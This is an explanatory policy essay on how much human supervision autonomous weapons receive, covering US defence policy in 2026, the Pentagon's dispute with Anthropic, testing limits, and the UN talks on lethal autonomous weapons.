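The argument is much weaker for a fixed building. Planners do not need to decide within minutes whether to strike a school that has stood in the same place for years. They choose to hurry such decisions because they want to hit many targets on the first day, which may be a sound military aim.

Staffing costs are another reason to reduce supervision. Keeping one seat occupied around the clock takes 21 eight-hour shifts a week, or 4.2 people working five shifts each. A Reaper has two seats, so constant flying takes at least 8.4 people, not counting leave, training, analysts or the crew that lands the aircraft. If one person could supervise four aircraft, the figure would fall to about one person per aircraft. That saving is large enough to explain why the Air Force keeps pursuing it, but the Tomahawk experiments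 suggest that supervisors notice less when they have too many machines to watch.

The same problem gets worse as the number of drones grows. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to offset China's larger forces. When the 24 months ended in August 2025, the press reported deliveries in the hundreds. The wider effort to field drones also had setbacks. Reuters reported that month that one drone boat had stalled during a Navy test off California and another had hit it and run over its deck.

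Replicator is weak evidence that buying more weapons reduces supervision. One of its first publicly named purchases was the Switchblade 600, which attacks a target that a person has picked. The programme bought more weapons, but no one has shown that it changed who approves an attack. That might change if the numbers become much larger. The Trump administration asked for $55 billion for the 2027 budget year for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over Replicator's work, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026). That is about 244 times the group's previous budget of $225 million.

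The administration had wanted $53.6 billion to expand drone production through a separate budget package, which by December seemed unlikely to pass. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Senate's spending bill contains a smaller sum, an additional $3 billion for the group.

Rivals' progress is the hardest of these pressures to assess. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, warned that the United States might face a competitor more willing to delegate authority to machines. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave "what's possible by the adversary" as a reason to update policy on autonomous weapons. The V2U gives the fear some basis, but a rival's use of such a weapon doesn't show that it works better than one with an operator. Each side can also cite the other's secret programmes as a reason for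 its own. Jamming is better documented as a cause, because it has already led both armies in Ukraine to let software finish attacks that a pilot began.

### What preserves supervision

Recognition errors are the most practical reason to keep a person involved. At the September hearing, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, said that statistical AI can fail differently from ordinary software. A small change in its input may produce a very different output, and investigators may not be able to work out why.

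An enemy can cause such errors deliberately. Paul Scharre describes an American experiment in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers spent six days teaching a robot to detect approaching marines, and then eight marines tried to reach it unnoticed. All eight succeeded. Some somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The robot had learned to recognise walking people, and none of the marines looked like one. A human guard would probably have found the box suspicious, although human crews also fall for inflatable tanks and other decoys.

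Tests can reveal some of these weaknesses, but rare errors take many trials to find. Suppose a team wants to be 95 per cent confident that a weapon picks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 attacks. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of no errors in *n* trials would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent at about 3,000 trials. The team therefore needs about 3,000 trials without an error, or about 4,700 in total if one error occurs. The trials also have to resemble the war in which soldiers will use the weapon, and a major software update may make the results obsolete.

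The Pentagon has had trouble meeting much lower standards. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed officials responsible for ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets, and published the results in October 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Four said their requirements did not match the department's guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts. These are ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, so the survey can't show how common the problems are, but it gives some reason to doubt that testing is ready to replace supervision.

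The law restrains commanders differently, by requiring armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, and take feasible precautions. A camera may help with the first duty, but it can't measure military advantage, which depends on the commander's plan. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that weapons with unpredictable effects make these duties harder to meet. But no general treaty rule requires a person to approve each shot. The Pentagon's directive doesn't ban any type of weapon, although Lawfare reports that many people inside and outside the department believe it does.

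Commanders have their own doubts, partly because they have to answer for what a weapon does. Pentagon leaders rejected a search missile that had passed its tests because they feared it would hit the wrong target. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in 2026 that troops "have to be very careful" about using AI to deliver lethal force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This distrust may fade as officers get used to the machines, even if the machines don't improve.

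### American policy in 2026

#### The dispute with Anthropic

In January, Hegseth ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force. The Pentagon also began requiring suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic, whose model Claude the military was already using, wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

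Hegseth insisted that Anthropic accept any use the Pentagon considered lawful. He sought to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect against foreign sabotage. President Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Anthropic sued.

The Pentagon says its AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself, yet it refused a contract that ruled this out. These positions are consistent if it objected mainly to a supplier setting the limit. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, agreed in May that a private company should not decide the rules, but wanted Congress to write them.

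#### The April targeting doctrine

The Joint Staff approved a new targeting doctrine in April, and Bloomberg News revealed its contents in June. The document isn't classified, but the Pentagon hasn't published it. It describes current practice as "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions", and future practice as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Air Force predicted the same shift from "in" to "on" the loop in 2009, and the Pentagon still places it in the future seventeen years later.

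The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them.

When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This may fairly describe offensive attacks at present. It doesn't fit Phalanx in automatic mode, unless the official regards switching it on as the critical decision or doesn't count the gun as AI. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, another official attributed the same rule to Directive 3000.09, which does not contain it. Officials have been making this mistake since at least 2021.

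#### The order to rewrite the directive

Both parties had criticised the directive before Trump ordered a new one. At a Senate hearing in May, the Republican Joni Ernst said the military was combining AI targeting with autonomous weapons faster than was foreseen when the directive was written. Michael replied that the policy "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from the war in Iran, and that he expected it to change more often.

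On 5 June 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The new version must ensure that the department adopts AI in a way that respects the chain of command. The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that troops rely on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy. Many observers consider this a response to Anthropic, according to the introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

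The memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and "controllable", which it defines as allowing people to monitor the system and correct it when necessary. A person who does this is on the loop, and the public text does not require anyone to approve an attack beforehand. The memorandum also cancelled a 2024 memorandum from President Biden and its associated guidance. That guidance had forbidden agencies to remove the human from decisions about using nuclear weapons, although other American policy statements contain the same commitment.

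The 90 days ended on 3 September. Nearly two weeks later, Oliverio still described the 2023 version as the Pentagon's current policy, and no revised directive had appeared publicly by early December. The department may have missed the deadline or chosen not to publish a new text. The memorandum ordered a classified annex within the same 90 days, so some of the new rules may never become public.

#### Senator Gallego's objections

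Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to ask how the Pentagon will prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has its own staff for civilian harm. The question is pointed because it follows cuts to the team that might have reviewed Minab.

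American forces depend on allies for airfields and permission to fly over their territory. Gallego's most unusual argument is that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing local civilians or allied troops so that the host government would send the Americans away. The Patriot that killed two British airmen in 2003 did not lead to such an expulsion. But a government might find such deaths harder to forgive if nobody had told it the weapon was there. Gallego also asks whether allies receive briefings about autonomous weapons on their soil.

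He asked for answers by 26 June and had received none when NOTUS interviewed him the week after he sent the letter. He told the website that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill, and therefore easier to go to war.

#### The Senate's defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. The Arms Control Association reports that it "largely endors[es]" the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons while setting conditions on them. The draft repeats the directive's phrase about "appropriate levels of human judgment" but spells out more of what a weapon must have:

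- supervision by human operators, with enough data for them to monitor the system
- a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that allows manual control
- records of the data and logic that it used to select targets

The draft would also write the senior review into law, create a database of failures and near misses, and bar AI from deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Its requirement for a way to intervene could go beyond the directive, which allows some unsupervised weapons after review. A weapon like the Harpy, whose crew apparently can't call it off, might not meet that requirement, depending largely on whether a timer or an automatic limit counted as a way to end the attack. Enforcing the testing rules would also take staff, and the administration has proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's test office by two-thirds.

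The bill has not become law. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate failed to open debate on its draft and had not returned to it by mid-November. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise, and both bills expire if Congress doesn't pass one by 3 January 2027. The autonomy rules could return even if that happens, because Democrats won control of both chambers in November and Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which the Senate's rules are largely based, is in line to chair the committee.

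#### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced a new command under a four-star officer to spread autonomous systems across the armed forces. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports him saying that war was changing faster than the Pentagon could buy equipment, and that Ukraine had shown the need to adapt weapons quickly. He wants large numbers of cheap autonomous systems alongside expensive weapons.

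Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to nominate a commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October 2027. Creating a full command of this kind requires a law, though the memo suggests that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* casts doubt on whether the defence bill will support the command.

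The command does not by itself change who approves an attack. Hegseth's testing plan could matter more for supervision. He wants to test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. Combat is the most realistic test because the enemy is trying to deceive the weapon. But testers may discover a flaw there, such as confusing ambulances with troop carriers, only after it has killed someone.

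### What other governments say

China set out its fullest public position in a working paper submitted to the UN talks in 2022. The paper separates "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, acts without any human intervention from start to finish, can't be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways its users might not expect. If a weapon must have all five traits to be unacceptable, almost nothing in service qualifies, and a manufacturer could avoid the label by adding an off switch, so China can favour a ban without giving up much.

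Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed tighter limits on autonomous weapons at the UN conference in November 2026 and dragged out the negotiations.

Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that it would not accept weapons that choose and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". As with the American phrase about appropriate judgment, the meaning depends on who decides what is appropriate. Britain has generally preferred guidance on how to apply existing law, rather than a new treaty.

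Ukraine was among the states that supported or were willing to accept a new protocol, according to LB.ua, even though it relies on drones more than almost any other country and has reason to avoid new limits on its weapons. It may expect the rules to allow software that follows a target marked by a pilot, since most proposals would restrict such software rather than ban it. It also has reason to want limits on weapons like the V2U.

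### The UN talks after November 2026

The states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November. The 1980 convention has separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the meeting, the convention's expert group had agreed on elements of possible rules for autonomous weapons but not on whether those rules should be binding.

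About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal treaty negotiations, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. The convention works by consensus among its 128 members, so a single objection can block a decision.

The compromise gives the expert group two years to draw up an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". A mandate to negotiate would have committed governments more clearly to a treaty.

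Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but admitted that it fell short of the binding treaty the secretary-general had wanted by the end of 2026. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both are right in a sense, because states have agreed for the first time to write something down, but nothing obliges them to follow it.

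Supporters of a treaty could leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere. In October, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations. They did so in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Campaigners took this route with the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. That treaty did ban the mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and five European states began leaving it in 2025 because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main producers might have the same difficulty.

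### How much supervision people think is enough

Those who want less supervision usually start from what an enemy might do. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, argues that policy on AI may be outdated within six months and must take account of adversaries' new capabilities. In 2009 Arkin made a more ambitious argument, that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel no fear or anger and don't need to shoot first to save themselves. Such a machine might have avoided the mistakes that the drone crew made in the Uruzgan case and the officers made on the Vincennes. But no armed force has published tests showing that a machine would do better in comparable circumstances, and the crew that shot down the Tornado did so partly because it trusted a machine.

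The ICRC wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons that directly target people or whose effects users can't predict, and restricts the rest. A ban on targeting people would still allow Phalanx and many drones that attack vehicles, even though vehicles usually have people in them. The UN human rights office says that without a ban, weapons that target people could become increasingly easy for armed groups and criminals to get. Opponents can reply that such a treaty would be very hard to verify, because an inspector examining a drone can't tell which mode its owner will use in a war. States have largely respected the convention's ban on blinding lasers even though it has no inspectors, but few armies felt they needed those lasers.

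Michael Horowitz takes a position between these two. He stresses that armed forces have used autonomous weapons for decades, and he worries less than many Democrats about the new directive because he trusts the military to want weapons that work. But he told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by passing a law that makes humans central to decisions about force. The history he cites shows that AI did not suddenly create these weapons, and that a ban on everything that fits the definition would cover ship defences that few people object to. It is less reassuring about newer weapons, because the older ones mostly attacked things that are hard to mistake, such as a radar signal or a missile flying at a ship. Forty years of experience with Phalanx are therefore little help in estimating how often a drone that hunts for trucks with a camera would attack the wrong one.
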